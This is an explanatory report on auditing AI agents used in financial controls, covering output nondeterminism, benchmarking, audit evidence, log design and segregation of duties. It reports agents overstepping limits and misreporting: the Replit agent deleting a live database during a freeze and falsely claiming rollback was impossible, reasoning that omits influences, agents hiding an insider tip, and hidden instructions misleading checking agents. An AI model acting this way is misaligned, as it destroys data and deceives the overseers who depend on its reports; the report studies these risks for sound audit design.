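Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected their order, and all 1,000 answers came out identical. The fix slowed the model. In a separate test with a smaller model, it increased the time for a job from 26 seconds to 42. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how SGLang, a program for running models, adopted the same approach.

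A company that runs its own open-weight model can use such software, but a customer of a vendor-hosted model depends on the vendor to do so. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) notes that vendors don't guarantee identical outputs even at temperature zero, and OpenAI's reasoning models don't support that setting, according to *Wrong and More Confident* (2026). Reasoning models work through a problem at length before answering, and *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that small rounding differences early on can lead them to quite different reasoning. Shorter answers vary less, according to *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026), because they contain fewer tokens that could change.

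### Financial tasks repeated sixteen times

Khatchadourian and Franco (2025), in *LLM Output Drift*, measured this variation on financial work. They gave five models three tasks: answering questions about three banks' annual reports, writing client summaries with a fixed disclaimer, and turning questions into database queries. Each model did each task 16 times at temperature zero and 16 times at 0.2, for 480 runs. The table shows the share of identical outputs at temperature zero.

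| Model | Questions on annual reports | Client summaries | Database queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Granite 3 8B | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 75% | 100% | 100% |
| Mistral Medium | 56% | 88% | 100% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 12.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% |

At temperature 0.2, every model except GPT-OSS-120B still produced identical queries. The answers about annual reports varied more, and only 56% of Qwen's were identical.

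Khatchadourian and Franco conclude that companies should use small models for regulated work, and that inconsistency in the largest models comes from their architecture. Thinking Machines Lab's experiment is strong evidence against the claim about architecture, because a model with nearly twice as many parameters as GPT-OSS-120B became fully repeatable when only the software running it changed. Khatchadourian and Franco also tested only five models, which is too few to separate the effect of size from other differences. Both researchers work for IBM, which makes Granite, one of the two models with perfect scores.

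The test counted two outputs as identical only if every character matched, so it would count a difference even when an agent worded its explanation differently but picked the same account, which doesn't change the ledger. But 16 runs is a small sample. According to the paper, a model that gave 16 identical outputs might still be consistent only 80.6% of the time.

### What current models repeat

Newer models' decisions also vary between runs. In July 2026, *DFAH-Bench* (Khatchadourian, 2026) ran GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 three times each on 100 invented cases. Half were alerts about suspicious transactions, and half were errors in financial data that the agent could fix, quarantine or escalate. On average, 95% of GPT-5.6 Terra's decisions and 94% of Claude Sonnet 5's matched the model's most common decision on the case. If every disagreement was two runs against one, GPT-5.6 Terra's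 decisions differed between runs on about 15% of cases, and Claude Sonnet 5's on about 17%.

The steps behind the decisions varied much more. The full sequence of tool calls, including inputs and results, matched the most common sequence only 52% of the time for GPT-5.6 Terra and 45% for Claude Sonnet 5. In one case, Claude searched for earlier fixes in all three runs but worded the search differently. Two searches found a record of 50 similar cases, and one found nothing. Claude escalated the problem in all three runs, once without that evidence.

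Such differences may usually be harmless. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) examined 1,140 runs by six models and found that agents mostly used the same tools in the same order. They varied in the details they gave each tool, but this variation was not significantly related to success.

Some differences would matter a great deal to an accountant, though. *Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026) reports that the older Claude Sonnet 4 quarantined a record with a negative trade price in all three runs but called the tool for alerting a person in only one. If the manufacturer's agent held doubtful invoices but alerted someone to only a third of them, it would pass a test of its decisions, but the other invoices would remain unrecorded.

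More open-ended judgments may vary more. *Evaluating Large Language Model Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (Liu, 2026) gave agents 700 months of simulated investment returns and eight possible predictors. The agents had to decide whether they could forecast returns better than the historical average does, a task closer to estimating a warranty reserve than to matching an invoice. Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra reached the same conclusion in all three runs on 70% to 85% of the samples. In an engineering test, *ChiProgramBench* (2026), GPT-6 Astra's scores on two identical trials differed by 15 percentage points on average, and Claude Opus 5.5's by 16. With guidance about what each circuit did, the gaps narrowed to 11 points for GPT-6 Astra and 7 for Claude Opus 5.5.

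Small models with a narrow job were much more consistent. In *DFAH-Bench*, Khatchadourian also had two of them run a reconciliation eight times for each of 50 cases, always with the same four checks. Every decision and tool call repeated exactly, apart from one case with formatting failures.

### Repeatable but wrong

An agent can also make the same mistake every time. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) covers 8,000 runs by four models. Consistent behavior generally went with correct answers, but not on hard tasks. Models behaved consistently in 61 pairings of a model with a hard task, and the answers were wrong in 52 of them.

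This limits a remedy that Khatchadourian and Franco suggest for high-stakes decisions, which is to run the agent several times and accept an answer only if the runs give the same one. Suppose the agent chooses the wrong account at random 5% of the time. If the company runs it three times and takes the majority answer, the error rate falls to about 0.7%. But if the agent always codes customs bills as freight, all three runs will give the same wrong answer, so repeating them won't help.

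Testing the agent once wouldn't be enough even if it always gave the same output for the same input. The auditor knows where the 2% rule divides invoices into two groups, but nobody knows which differences between invoices will change an agent's output. It may code one customs bill correctly every time and still get a bill from another port wrong.

*Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) gives some idea of how sensitive models can be to small changes in the input. At temperature zero, GPT-4o mini, an older model, gave distinct outputs in 24% of runs with identical inputs and 57% of runs with slightly altered inputs. Some of this increase is expected, because rewording a question may reasonably change the wording of the answer.

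### When last year's test still counts

Benchmarking lets an auditor carry the result of a test from one year to the next. The manufacturer's auditor tests the 2% rule this year to set a baseline. Next year, the auditor confirms that nobody has changed the rule and relies on the earlier test. The PCAOB explains in paragraph .B28 of AS 2201 that entirely automated controls are "generally not subject to breakdowns due to human failure".

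Under the conditions in paragraph .B29, general controls over program changes, access and computer operations must be effective, and the auditor must keep testing them. The auditor must also verify that the control itself hasn't changed since the baseline. Paragraph .B30 adds that a control may depend on data and settings, such as the table of rates used in an interest calculation.

The premise about human failure also holds for an agent, which doesn't get tired or distracted. For ordinary software, that is nearly enough to justify relying on a single test, because a working rule keeps working until something around it changes. But an agent can make a mistake even when nothing has changed. Uniqus Consultech's two assumptions about software were that it behaves the same way each time and that it changes only through managed releases. A test of one depends on the first assumption, and benchmarking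 depends on both.

Paragraph .B31 lists three factors for deciding whether a control suits benchmarking, and an agent on a vendor-hosted model does poorly on all of them.

The auditor considers how closely the control matches a defined program within an application. The 2% rule is a few identifiable lines of code. An agent's decision depends on the vendor's model and servers, the company's prompt, the documents the agent retrieves and any notes it keeps. The manufacturer can list and lock its own parts, but it can't inspect the vendor's model or servers.

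Testing once and relying on the result suits an application that changes little from one period to the next, but vendors often replace AI models and companies revise their prompts. Liu added one sentence telling agents to claim a successful forecast only if the evidence passed a 5% significance test. On samples with no real pattern, Claude Opus 5.5's rate of success claims fell from 34% to 3%. But where a weak pattern did exist, the rate also fell, from 74% to 45%. A prompt edit that looks like a small improvement can therefore produce a control with quite different errors.

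**Compilation dates.** Programmers compile code into a working program. If a reliable report shows that they last compiled it before the baseline test, the auditor has evidence that the program hasn't changed since. The nearest equivalent for a hosted model is a dated name, such as claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929, but the name doesn't identify the software that runs the model. Khatchadourian and Franco write that in September 2025, Anthropic traced odd outputs from Claude to a wrongly compiled program for picking tokens, which caused trouble only at certain batch sizes. A dated model name wouldn't necessarily have revealed the problem.

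Under paragraph .B32, benchmarking can be especially effective for purchased software when program changes are unlikely, for example because the vendor doesn't let customers alter the code. This restriction gives little assurance for a hosted model because the vendor can still change the model. Apart from the gaps KPMG warns of, a SOC 1 report on the vendor's controls can be out of date. If much time has passed since the period the report covers, paragraph .B24 requires the auditor to ask management about later changes, but management may not know of any.

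An open-weight model on the manufacturer's own computers is a better candidate. The manufacturer can keep the same model file, record a digital fingerprint that would reveal any change, and lock the software that runs the model. The baseline would still have to be an error rate measured on many invoices instead of a test of one. Paragraph .B33 also requires a new baseline after a while, partly because the business may change. In its example, a control designed for positive amounts stops working when credits appear. An agent tested on English invoices might have similar trouble when the manufacturer takes on its first Brazilian supplier.

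### Pinning, seeds and regression tests

A company can pin a model's version by requesting a specific dated release instead of the vendor's current version under a general name. Pinning limits changes between versions, but it doesn't stop variation between runs and isn't always possible. Liu could get GPT-6.1 Sol and Terra only under undated names, so Liu reran the original test alongside the new one. In the rerun, the models' rates of false success claims were 20% and 41%, close to the original 16% and 44%, so there was no sign of a large change. The manufacturer could make the same check every month.

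A fixed seed is a number that makes software repeat its sequence of random choices. *The Deterministic Horizon* notes that it has no effect at temperature zero, where the software makes no random choices. It also doesn't control the size of a vendor's batches. In *Replayable Financial Agents*, Khatchadourian recommends recording the seed but says it doesn't guarantee an exact repeat. An auditor shouldn't accept a fixed seed as evidence that the agent is consistent.

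Regression tests are more useful. The company reruns a fixed set of cases after every change and compares the results with the earlier ones. Suppose the old and new versions of a model each code 294 of 300 invoices correctly. Both score 98%, but if the old version's six errors were on stationery invoices and the new version's are on construction bills, the new version could cause much larger misstatements. The company therefore has to compare the answers case by case.

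It also has to know how many answers would change without a new version. If two runs of the old version differ on 5 of the 300 invoices, a new version that differs from the old one on 6 may be no different. A difference on 25 would need investigation. Running each case only a few times can miss variation. *Replayable Financial Agents* gives the example of a system that returns a second answer 10% of the time. Three runs will all agree 73% of the time, but eight runs will all agree only 43% of the time.

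The company should retest after every known update before it lets the agent post again. Under paragraph .53, the auditor can rely on a new control at year-end only if it has been in effect long enough to test. An update on December 20 leaves eleven days, which may be too few, so a company that can pin the model should probably postpone the update until after the close.

### How many clean tests are enough

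If an agent fails at a rate of *p*, it will pass *n* independent tests in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which this probability is 5%, which gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). The table applies this limit to a month with 10,000 invoices.

| Tests without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate | Failures in 10,000 invoices at that rate |
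|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 9,500 |
| 25 | 11.3% | 1,130 |
| 60 | 4.9% | 490 |
| 299 | 1.0% | 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |

An auditor therefore learns almost nothing about an agent's failure rate from a single success. One success is enough for the 2% rule only because the auditor also knows how the rule works.

By convention, auditors often test about 25 instances of a control that a person performs many times a day, though AS 2201 doesn't set a number. Judging by the sample alone, a clerk who passes all 25 tests could still fail about one time in nine. But the auditor also has evidence from walking through the process, questioning the clerk and considering the clerk's competence. The auditor may also know how the control performed in earlier years, and a supervisor may check the clerk's work.

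The auditor also doesn't rely on this control alone. However well the controls seem to work, paragraph .B7 requires substantive procedures, which test the figures themselves, such as asking suppliers to confirm what the company owes them. AS 2201 requires an opinion on ICFR as a whole, not on each control, and allows an effective control to have some deviations. A failed check leads to a wrong entry only if the invoice was wrong. If 200 of 10,000 invoices are wrong and the clerk misses 10% of those, 20 wrong invoices get through.

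Substantive procedures and a supervisor's checks also help when an agent does the work, but a clerk's training, understanding and fear of discovery don't carry over. An agent's mistakes may also be concentrated in one kind of invoice. Suppose 3% of invoices are construction bills and the agent gets every one wrong. A random sample of 25 invoices has a 47% chance of including no construction bills. A sample that small is hard to justify for an agent unless something else checks its work.

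### Thousands of cheap tests

One reply is that a company can test an agent far more often than a clerk. A clerk who takes four minutes per invoice would need 200 hours to process 3,000 test invoices, while an agent could process them overnight. If the agent made no mistakes, the upper limit on its failure rate would be 0.1%, which is much better evidence than any company has about its clerks. An accountant has to establish the right answers first, but the company can reuse them after every update.

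This reply is strong as long as the test invoices resemble the live ones. Suppose all 3,000 come from last year, and the manufacturer then buys a business in Brazil. The new business's invoices make up 4% of the total, and the agent gets 30% of them wrong. These errors alone bring the overall rate to 1.2%, twelve times the supposed limit. Another 30,000 tests on last year's invoices wouldn't reveal the problem. Neither would running 30 invoices 100 times each, which would mainly show how consistent the agent is on those 30.

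The manufacturer should therefore keep drawing new tests from live invoices. If an accountant checked 25 at random every week, the company would have 1,300 results by the end of the year, including some from Brazil. It could add checks on rare or large invoices. Deloitte similarly warns that "set-and-forget" doesn't work for generative AI, and recommends watching the number and size of transactions and how often people override the system.

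### FEI's four ways to test outcomes

The Financial Executives International (FEI) framework is built around this kind of testing. FEI's Committee on Corporate Reporting, a group of controllers and other accounting leaders from large companies, developed it with input from academics. According to FEI Daily, companies can use the framework's four approaches separately or together, depending on the risk.

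For the payables agent, human review could mean a clerk checks every posting above $5,000. Performance testing would compare the agent's coding with an accountant's on invoices the accountant has already coded. In multi-model validation, a second model would code the same invoices as the agent, and a clerk would settle any disagreements. This helps only if the two models make different mistakes. Data analytics would look for odd patterns in the ledger. If freight is usually 4% of purchases and drops to 1% in March, the agent may have started coding it to another account, perhaps because the vendor changed the model without notice.

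None of these approaches requires the agent to give the same output twice, so they suit an agent better than a test of one does. Each can still miss errors. For example, if the agent codes $10,000 of freight as repairs and $10,000 of repairs as freight, both totals look normal. FEI's framework includes a process for resolving outliers, but management still has to decide how many outcomes to test and what error rate it can accept.

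A company can also keep the model out of the control. KPMG (2026) reports that early adopters are using AI to write code, because the code gives repeatable results that an auditor can verify. The manufacturer could have a model write rules for coding the invoices of its 50 most regular suppliers, and an accountant could review them. The rules would then run without the model, so the auditor could test each one once and benchmark it in later years. Only invoices that the rules can't handle would go to the agent, and those would still need the larger samples.

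## An agent's records and explanations as audit evidence

Error rates show how often an agent is wrong, but an auditor sometimes has to understand a particular posting. Suppose the manufacturer's agent posted a $48,000 invoice in December without a goods receipt. If a clerk had done this, the auditor would ask the clerk why. The auditor can also ask the agent and will get a quick, well-written answer, but needs other evidence to know whether it is true.

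### What auditors accept as evidence

Asking people is the weakest of the PCAOB's four ways to test a control, and under a note to paragraph .50 of AS 2201, inquiry alone can't support a conclusion that a control works. Auditors still ask many questions, especially in walkthroughs. Paragraph .38 encourages them to ask about more than the transaction they are following. For example, a clerk explaining one freight bill may mention that customs bills go to somebody else, which the auditor might not have known to ask about.

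*AS 1105*, the PCAOB's general standard on audit evidence, defines inquiry as seeking information from "knowledgeable persons". An agent isn't a person, so its answers probably count as information produced by the company, which the standard treats separately. Under paragraph .10, the auditor has to test whether such information is accurate and complete, or test the controls that keep it so. Auditors already do this with lists of unpaid invoices from the accounting system. AS 1105 doesn't mention agents, so this is an interpretation, but it would stop an auditor from treating an agent's fluent explanation as a knowledgeable person's answer.

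Agents also complicate observation and re-performance. According to paragraph .16, people may carry out a process differently when observed, and some models also behave differently when they recognize a test. Paragraph .20 describes re-performance as an independent execution of the control. Running the same agent again isn't independent, because it may repeat its mistake, so someone has to redo the match from the original documents.

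Under paragraph .08, evidence from a knowledgeable source outside the company is generally more reliable than evidence from inside it. Evidence the auditor obtains directly is more reliable than evidence obtained indirectly, and original documents are more reliable than converted ones. The company's own information is more reliable when its controls over that information work. Under paragraph .05, more evidence can't make up for poor quality, so asking the agent for its reasons repeatedly adds little to asking once.

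Amendments to AS 1105 apply to audits of fiscal years beginning on or after December 15, 2025, so if the manufacturer's fiscal year is the calendar year, they first affect its 2026 audit. The amendments add paragraph .10A, which covers electronic information that a company receives from outside and gives to its auditor, such as purchase orders and shipping documents. The SEC's *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board; Notice of Filing of Proposed Rules* (2024) explains that the earlier standards didn't specify what auditors should do with such information. Auditors must now understand where it came from and how the company received, kept and processed it. They must also test whether the company modified it, or test the controls over its handling.

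The new paragraph matters when an agent reads a supplier's invoice and stores the contents as data. If the agent leaves out a freight charge, an auditor who receives only the stored record can't see the omission.

### What the Replit agent said and what happened

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software entrepreneurs' community SaaStr, was building an app with Replit's AI agent. He had ordered a freeze on changes. Fortune's *AI coding tool Replit wiped database, called it a catastrophic failure* (2025) reports that the agent still deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. A July 18 post by Lemkin, reproduced in Geeks Around Globe's *Replit AI Agent Deleted a Company's Live Database*, suggests that the deletion happened on July 17.

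The first-hand accounts come from Lemkin and Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive. The agent's statements became public mainly through Lemkin, who questioned the agent and posted about its replies.

| Question | The agent's statement | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Did it delete the data? | Yes, without permission | Masad confirmed that it deleted data from the production database |
| Could anyone restore the data? | No, it had destroyed every version | The rollback worked |
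| How bad was the damage? | It had destroyed months of work, 95 on a scale of 100 | Lemkin was about nine days into the project and got the data back |
| Why did it happen? | It "panicked" | None |

The second row mattered most in practice. In a post that LatestLY's *Replit AI Goes Rogue* reproduces, Lemkin wrote that the agent had wrongly called a database rollback impossible. The Stack's *Vibe coding CEO deletes production database* notes that Replit's quick-start guide described rollbacks as covering database changes. Lemkin could have checked the agent's claim against the guide, and trying the rollback was a better test than asking the agent more questions.

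Even people's accounts differ on who recovered the data. Fortune credits Lemkin, while a Fast Company article reposted in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* credits Replit. A system log of the restoration could settle who did.

Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* reports that when Lemkin questioned the agent, it said it had panicked. That explanation can't establish whether it did, because people often write something similar after an accident, and a model trained on their writing could produce the same sentence whatever had caused the deletion. Earlier in the project, the agent had also written Lemkin an apology that he thought contained lies or half-truths.

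NDTV reports that Masad promised Lemkin a refund and an investigation into what had happened. He also said Replit was separating its development and production databases. That change restricts what the agent can do, so it would help whether or not the agent's explanation was true.

A similar false statement could easily lead a company to misstate its accounts. Suppose the payables agent deletes 300 invoices worth $900,000 and tells the controller that nobody can restore them, so staff re-enter them by hand. If IT later restores the originals from a backup and nobody removes the duplicates, the company's recorded liabilities will be $900,000 too high. SaaStr's *Replit's new release address most of the challenges we hit vibe coding* sensibly concludes that companies need backup and recovery procedures that don't depend on the AI system's information.

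### Why an agent can't simply remember its reason

When an auditor questions a clerk in February about a December posting, the clerk tries to remember it. The memory may be poor or self-serving, but it comes from someone who was present at the time.

An agent questioned in February about a December decision receives the auditor's question, perhaps with the December log and its own notes, and writes an answer that fits them. That text doesn't include the calculations behind the decision, and the vendor may have replaced the model since. If the log shows that the agent opened a warehouse message before posting, the agent can report this, but so can anyone else who reads the log. Without the log, the agent can only infer what it probably did.

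An auditor who asks an agent to explain an action immediately afterward may still get an inaccurate explanation. Within the same session, the model can draw on some intermediate results from its earlier work, but nothing guarantees that it will report them correctly. The auditor's question also becomes part of the text the model uses to produce its answer. If the auditor asks, "Did you post this because the warehouse confirmed delivery?", the question supplies a good reason that the agent can adopt.

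The auditor could ask the agent the same neutral question about a posting in several fresh sessions. If the agent gives three different reasons, at least some of them are incomplete or wrong. Consistent answers show only that the agent repeats the same reason, which could still be wrong.

### Whether reasoning text shows what drove the answer

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer or act. This text seems more promising as audit evidence than a later explanation because it comes before the decision and can influence it. But factors the model never writes down can also influence the decision.

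Anthropic tested this in its 2025 study *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. The researchers gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that an expert favored a certain answer. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably caused the switch. In those cases, the reasoning models they tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1, usually didn't mention the hint in their reasoning.

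Those models are old, so the manufacturer can't use the result to estimate how often its current agent would leave out such an influence, but it could run the same kind of test on that agent. Suppose it gives the agent an invoice with no goods receipt 20 times, and the agent holds it 18 times. It then adds the line "Purchasing has already approved this" and runs the invoice another 20 times, and the agent posts it 15 times. The added line has clearly changed the agent's behavior. If only 4 of the explanations for those 15 postings mention the line, a reviewer reading the other 11 wouldn't learn that it had influenced the agent.

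Results from 2026 give other reasons to check what an agent writes against what it did. peralice found that Claude Fable 5.2 misreported numbers in its own code. In Khatchadourian's tests, Claude Sonnet 5 escalated a data problem three times but found the supporting record only twice. If it had cited that record all three times, one explanation would have been false, and only its search log would have shown this. Neither test measured how faithful the models' reasoning was in general.

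Reasoning text is most useful to an auditor when it reveals misconduct. Andon Labs used it to show that models had made up prices on purpose, and a stated plan to mislead a supplier needs investigation whether or not the agent carried it out. But the absence of such a plan doesn't show that the agent was honest, because an agent can leave things out of what it writes, as the trading agent did when it kept its insider tip out of its reports to its manager. Some vendors also give customers only a summary of the reasoning, so the auditor may be reading one model's account of what another wrote.

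### Four kinds of record

An agent can leave at least four kinds of record of the same transaction.

| Record | What it can prove | Who could alter it |
|---|---|---|
| Log from an independent system, such as the bank's | That an event happened, when, and under which account | That system's administrators, who for a bank are outside the company |
| Tool-call record | What the agent requested and what came back | Whoever runs the agent's software, and the agent itself if it can write to the log |
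| The agent's narrative | What the agent told people | The agent, and anyone who can edit its notes or influence what it writes |
| Reasoning text | What the model wrote before acting | The vendor, if it shortens the text, and whoever stores it |

Independent logs are the strongest evidence of events, but they don't show the agent's reasons. A bank's record proves that $4,000 reached an account, but not that the manufacturer owed the money. The accounting system's log is less independent than the bank's because the company's administrators may be able to change it. The same caution applies if the agent has administrator access, since it may also be able to change the log.

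A tool-call record shows that the agent opened a receipt, but not that the receipt was genuine or that the agent considered its contents. Similarly, a request to post an entry doesn't prove that the entry was posted, so the auditor has to find it in the ledger. The most useful comparison is therefore usually between records from different systems.

*Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu, 2026) shows how tool-call records can be nearly useless to an auditor. It describes agents that checked the identities of applicants for a consumer credit product. The agents' tools kept logs that were good enough for fixing software faults. But the log entries didn't include the case number, so an auditor who started with one applicant's case couldn't reliably find the document searches and policy checks behind the decision.

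The company then required every tool call to carry that number, so internal audit could reconstruct the full chain of calls for any case. To do this, the company had to change and retest every tool. The manufacturer would have a similar problem tracing calls if its agent made six tool calls for each of 10,000 December invoices. Without invoice numbers in the log, the auditor would have 60,000 entries and no reliable way to match them to the invoices, especially if the agent worked on several invoices at once.

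Guda and colleagues also add a sequence number to each event in a case, so a deleted entry leaves a gap. They prove that an automatic check of the log passes exactly when a case meets five conditions, including that the agent used only permitted tools and a currently approved policy. The proof assumes that every action goes through the logged route and that nobody can rewrite the log. If an agent or script can call a tool directly, the check may pass a case that broke the rules. Guda and colleagues call this the main way the guarantee fails in practice.

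A log can also be complete and accurate when the actions it records are wrong. In the same deployment, the compliance team dropped an extra identity check for some applicants, but the agents kept applying the old policy because a reviewer hadn't yet approved the new one for them to use. Internal audit found the problem, which the system's own monitoring had missed.

This evidence comes from practitioners describing their own deployment, and outsiders can't check it because the operational and audit records are confidential. The missing case number is still a plausible problem for any company that connects an agent to tools built for other purposes.

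Companies also have to keep the logs long enough for auditors to use them. Guda and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act requires companies that use high-risk systems to keep automatic logs for at least six months. A manufacturer that kept its payables agent's logs for only six months would have deleted January's logs well before the auditor finished the year-end work.

### Keeping the agent's reasoning apart from its authority

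If an agent's explanation can't show why a payment was allowed, the company can have something other than the agent decide whether to allow it. Gong, Samawi and Medda (2026) propose such a design in *Authority–Inference Separation in Agentic Finance*. The agent may use any method to work out what to do, but it can't carry out the payment itself.

The agent first fills in a structured request, called a financial action intent. For a payment, this includes the amount, the recipient, the agent's identity, the person who answers for it, and the version of the policy that applies. Separate software with fixed rules checks the request against the company's limits and approvals. The software either refuses the request or issues a single-use permission, and records a reason code in both cases.

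The payment system then checks the permission itself. It pays only if the permission is genuine, unexpired, and unused, and if it matches a digital fingerprint of the exact request. If someone changes the recipient after approval, the fingerprint no longer matches and the payment fails.

The system keeps the model's reasoning for diagnosis but gives it no authority. The official explanation of why the payment went ahead is the list of rules the payment passed. An auditor can later rerun those fixed rules using the saved request, policy and approvals, and should get the same result. This avoids the repeatability problem because the auditor doesn't have to rerun the model.

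Gong and colleagues compared three versions of the design on 48 invented cases. In one, the agent could pay directly. In another, the software running the agent checked the policy first. The third used the separate permission.

| Result | Direct agent | Policy check beside the agent | Separate permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorized actions accepted, of 36 | 36 | 20 | 0 |
| Valid actions accepted, of 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
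| Undelivered services marked complete, of 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Share of 13 evidence fields filled | 38.5% | 53.8% | 100% |
| Decisions an auditor could replay, of 48 | 0 | 0 | 48 |

The policy check running alongside the agent blocked payments that were over the limit or lacked approval. It failed when someone changed the recipient after the check or reused an approval.

These results show that the mechanism works as designed, but not how it would perform in a company. The test used no live language model, and Gong and colleagues wrote both the cases and the weaker designs they compared the mechanism with. They didn't test it against stolen keys, collusion or a compromised control system. They acknowledge that the perfect evidence score means only that every field was filled in, not that the contents were true.

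They also acknowledge that a replay can show that a payment followed the policy, but not that the policy was sensible. And the saved evidence covers only payments that went through the system. If every payment did, an auditor might be able to test every decision instead of a sample. To find out, the auditor could start from the bank's list of payments and look for the company's evidence for each one. If the bank lists 1,204 payments in December and the company has evidence for 1,200, four payments took another route, and the auditor should examine those first.

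### One payment through the records

Suppose the manufacturer adopts this design. On December 29 it pays $18,400 to a supplier for 460 castings at $40 each. The agent prepared the payment and the controller approved it.

| What the auditor wants to know | Best record | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Did the money leave, and where did it go? | The bank's record, obtained from the bank | Whether the company owed it |
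| Did the company owe it? | Purchase order, warehouse receipt and the supplier's original invoice | Whether the agent used them |
| What did the agent look at and request? | Tool-call records with the invoice number, and the saved request | Why it made the request |
| Who or what allowed the payment? | The rules passed, the policy version and the controller's approval | Whether the controller checked anything |
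| How did it reach the accounts? | The ledger entry and the accounting system's log | Whether the account was right |
| Why did the agent propose it? | Reasoning text and notes | Whether they reflect what drove the decision |

The auditor redoes the match, and all three documents agree on 460 castings and $18,400. Replaying the control decision gives the same approval as in December. But the bank's record shows that the money went to an account the company added to its vendor file only on December 20. The agent's note reads "New bank details confirmed with supplier." The tool-call records show that the agent opened an email announcing the change, but not that it contacted the supplier.

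Paragraph .29 of AS 1105 requires the auditor to resolve such a conflict. The auditor should first find out whether the agent could have reached the supplier by a route that the log doesn't cover, and whether the team that keeps the vendor file made its own check. If asked again, the agent might just repeat the note. The auditor can also write to the supplier, using contact details the company held before the email arrived, and ask for a direct reply.

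If the supplier doesn't recognize the account, the manufacturer has probably paid a fraudster. Its ledger shows the invoice as settled, although it still owes the supplier $18,400. The separate permission didn't stop the payment because its rules compared the recipient with the vendor file, which was wrong, and every replay would result in the same approval.

If the account belongs to the supplier, the payment was correct, but the agent's note may still have been false. The auditor should then search the other December payments for the same sentence and check each match against the tool-call records.

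## Monitoring and segregation of duties when one agent checks another

A person would need days to check every December payment against the tool-call records, so the manufacturer might have a second agent check the payments that the first one prepares. This resembles segregation of duties, in which companies divide a transaction among several people so that nobody can both cause an error or fraud and conceal it. Whether dividing the work between agents does the same depends on what the agents share.

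### Why splitting duties works among people

At the manufacturer, the clerk posts invoices, the vendor team maintains the suppliers' bank details, and the controller releases payments. To pay a fake supplier, the clerk would need the vendor team to add it to the supplier file and the controller to release the money.

These people know different things. Someone on the vendor team may notice that the supplier's address is a private house, and the controller may remember that the plant stopped buying castings in October. They also have different interests, since the controller gains nothing from the clerk's theft and could lose their job over it.

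The clerk could ask colleagues to join in, but one of them might report the request. If each of two colleagues has a 30% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 51%. The clerk can't find out beforehand who would keep quiet.

### What two agents can share

KPMG warns in a 2026 paper that agents can undermine segregation of duties by collapsing separate roles into "a single orchestrated process". KPMG thinks the risk is greater when the agents use the same model. People on a team bring different perspectives that act as a check, whereas one flaw in a shared model can affect every agent at once.

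Besides a model, agents can share instructions, memory and tools. If both agents' instructions contain a policy that wrongly assigns customs duty to the freight account, the checking agent will confirm the mistake. If they share memory, the checking agent may treat the payables agent's note that a supplier has confirmed its new bank details as evidence. If they share a tool that returns only the first 500 lines of a long list, neither agent sees the rest.

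Neither agent has anything to gain from theft or to lose by being caught. That removes the usual motive for collusion, but also the risk that deters people from proposing it. An outsider may need only one instruction, hidden in a document both agents read, to get a false invoice past them.

*Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) notes that Microsoft's guidance gives the example of one agent preparing transactions and another validating them. The paper also cites the objection that agents can in effect approve their own requests "by routing through each other". The AI chief executive that granted most of its shopkeeper's requests came close to this kind of self-approval.

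Separate permissions still help, even if the two agents are otherwise identical, because software enforces them whatever the model does. If the payables agent can't release payments and the checking agent can't post invoices, one faulty agent can't complete the whole transaction on its own.

But the people who control the agents also have to be separate. COSO recommends separating the ability to configure AI settings from the authority to approve or review outputs. A systems analyst who can alone edit both agents' instructions in effect holds both the clerk's and the controller's jobs, and doesn't need to persuade a colleague to collude. The manufacturer's list of duties that no one person may combine should include editing the two agents' prompts.

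### What a second reviewer adds when misses overlap

Suppose suppliers send the manufacturer 2,000 wrong invoices a year. The payables agent misses 5% of them, or 100, and the checking agent also misses 5% of the wrong invoices it checks. If their misses are independent, both agents miss 0.25% of the wrong invoices (0.05 × 0.05), or five a year.

If the misses are correlated, the chance that both agents miss an error is

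*p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*)

where *p* is each agent's miss rate and *ρ* is the correlation between their misses. The correlation is 0 if the misses are unrelated and 1 if both agents always miss the same errors. With a correlation of 0.6, the result is 0.0025 + 0.6 × 0.05 × 0.95, or about 3.1%. That is 62 invoices, more than twelve times as many as with independent misses.

The checking agent is still useful, since it catches 38 of the 100 invoices the payables agent missed. But a company that assumed the two agents' errors were independent would expect it to catch 95.

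Adding more agents helps little. If every pair of reviewers has correlation *ρ*, *n* reviewers provide as much information as *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent ones. At a correlation of 0.6, two reviewers are equivalent to 1.25 independent ones, ten are equivalent to about 1.6, and no number is equivalent to more than 1.67.

### How much models' errors overlap

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Random choices among the three wrong answers would have matched a third of the time. Some of this overlap is probably because certain wrong answers are more tempting than others.

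The overlap in mistakes was greater between models from the same company and between more accurate models, even those from different companies. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade others, it overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company, because it marked shared mistakes as correct. A checking agent could overrate a payables agent for the same reason.

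Newer models have the same problem. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judge which of two answers was better. On 400 pairs, each model was right 91% to 93% of the time, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56, and on a second dataset it was 0.60. A correlation of 0.6 is therefore plausible for strong models from three different companies, although judging answers is a different task from checking invoices.

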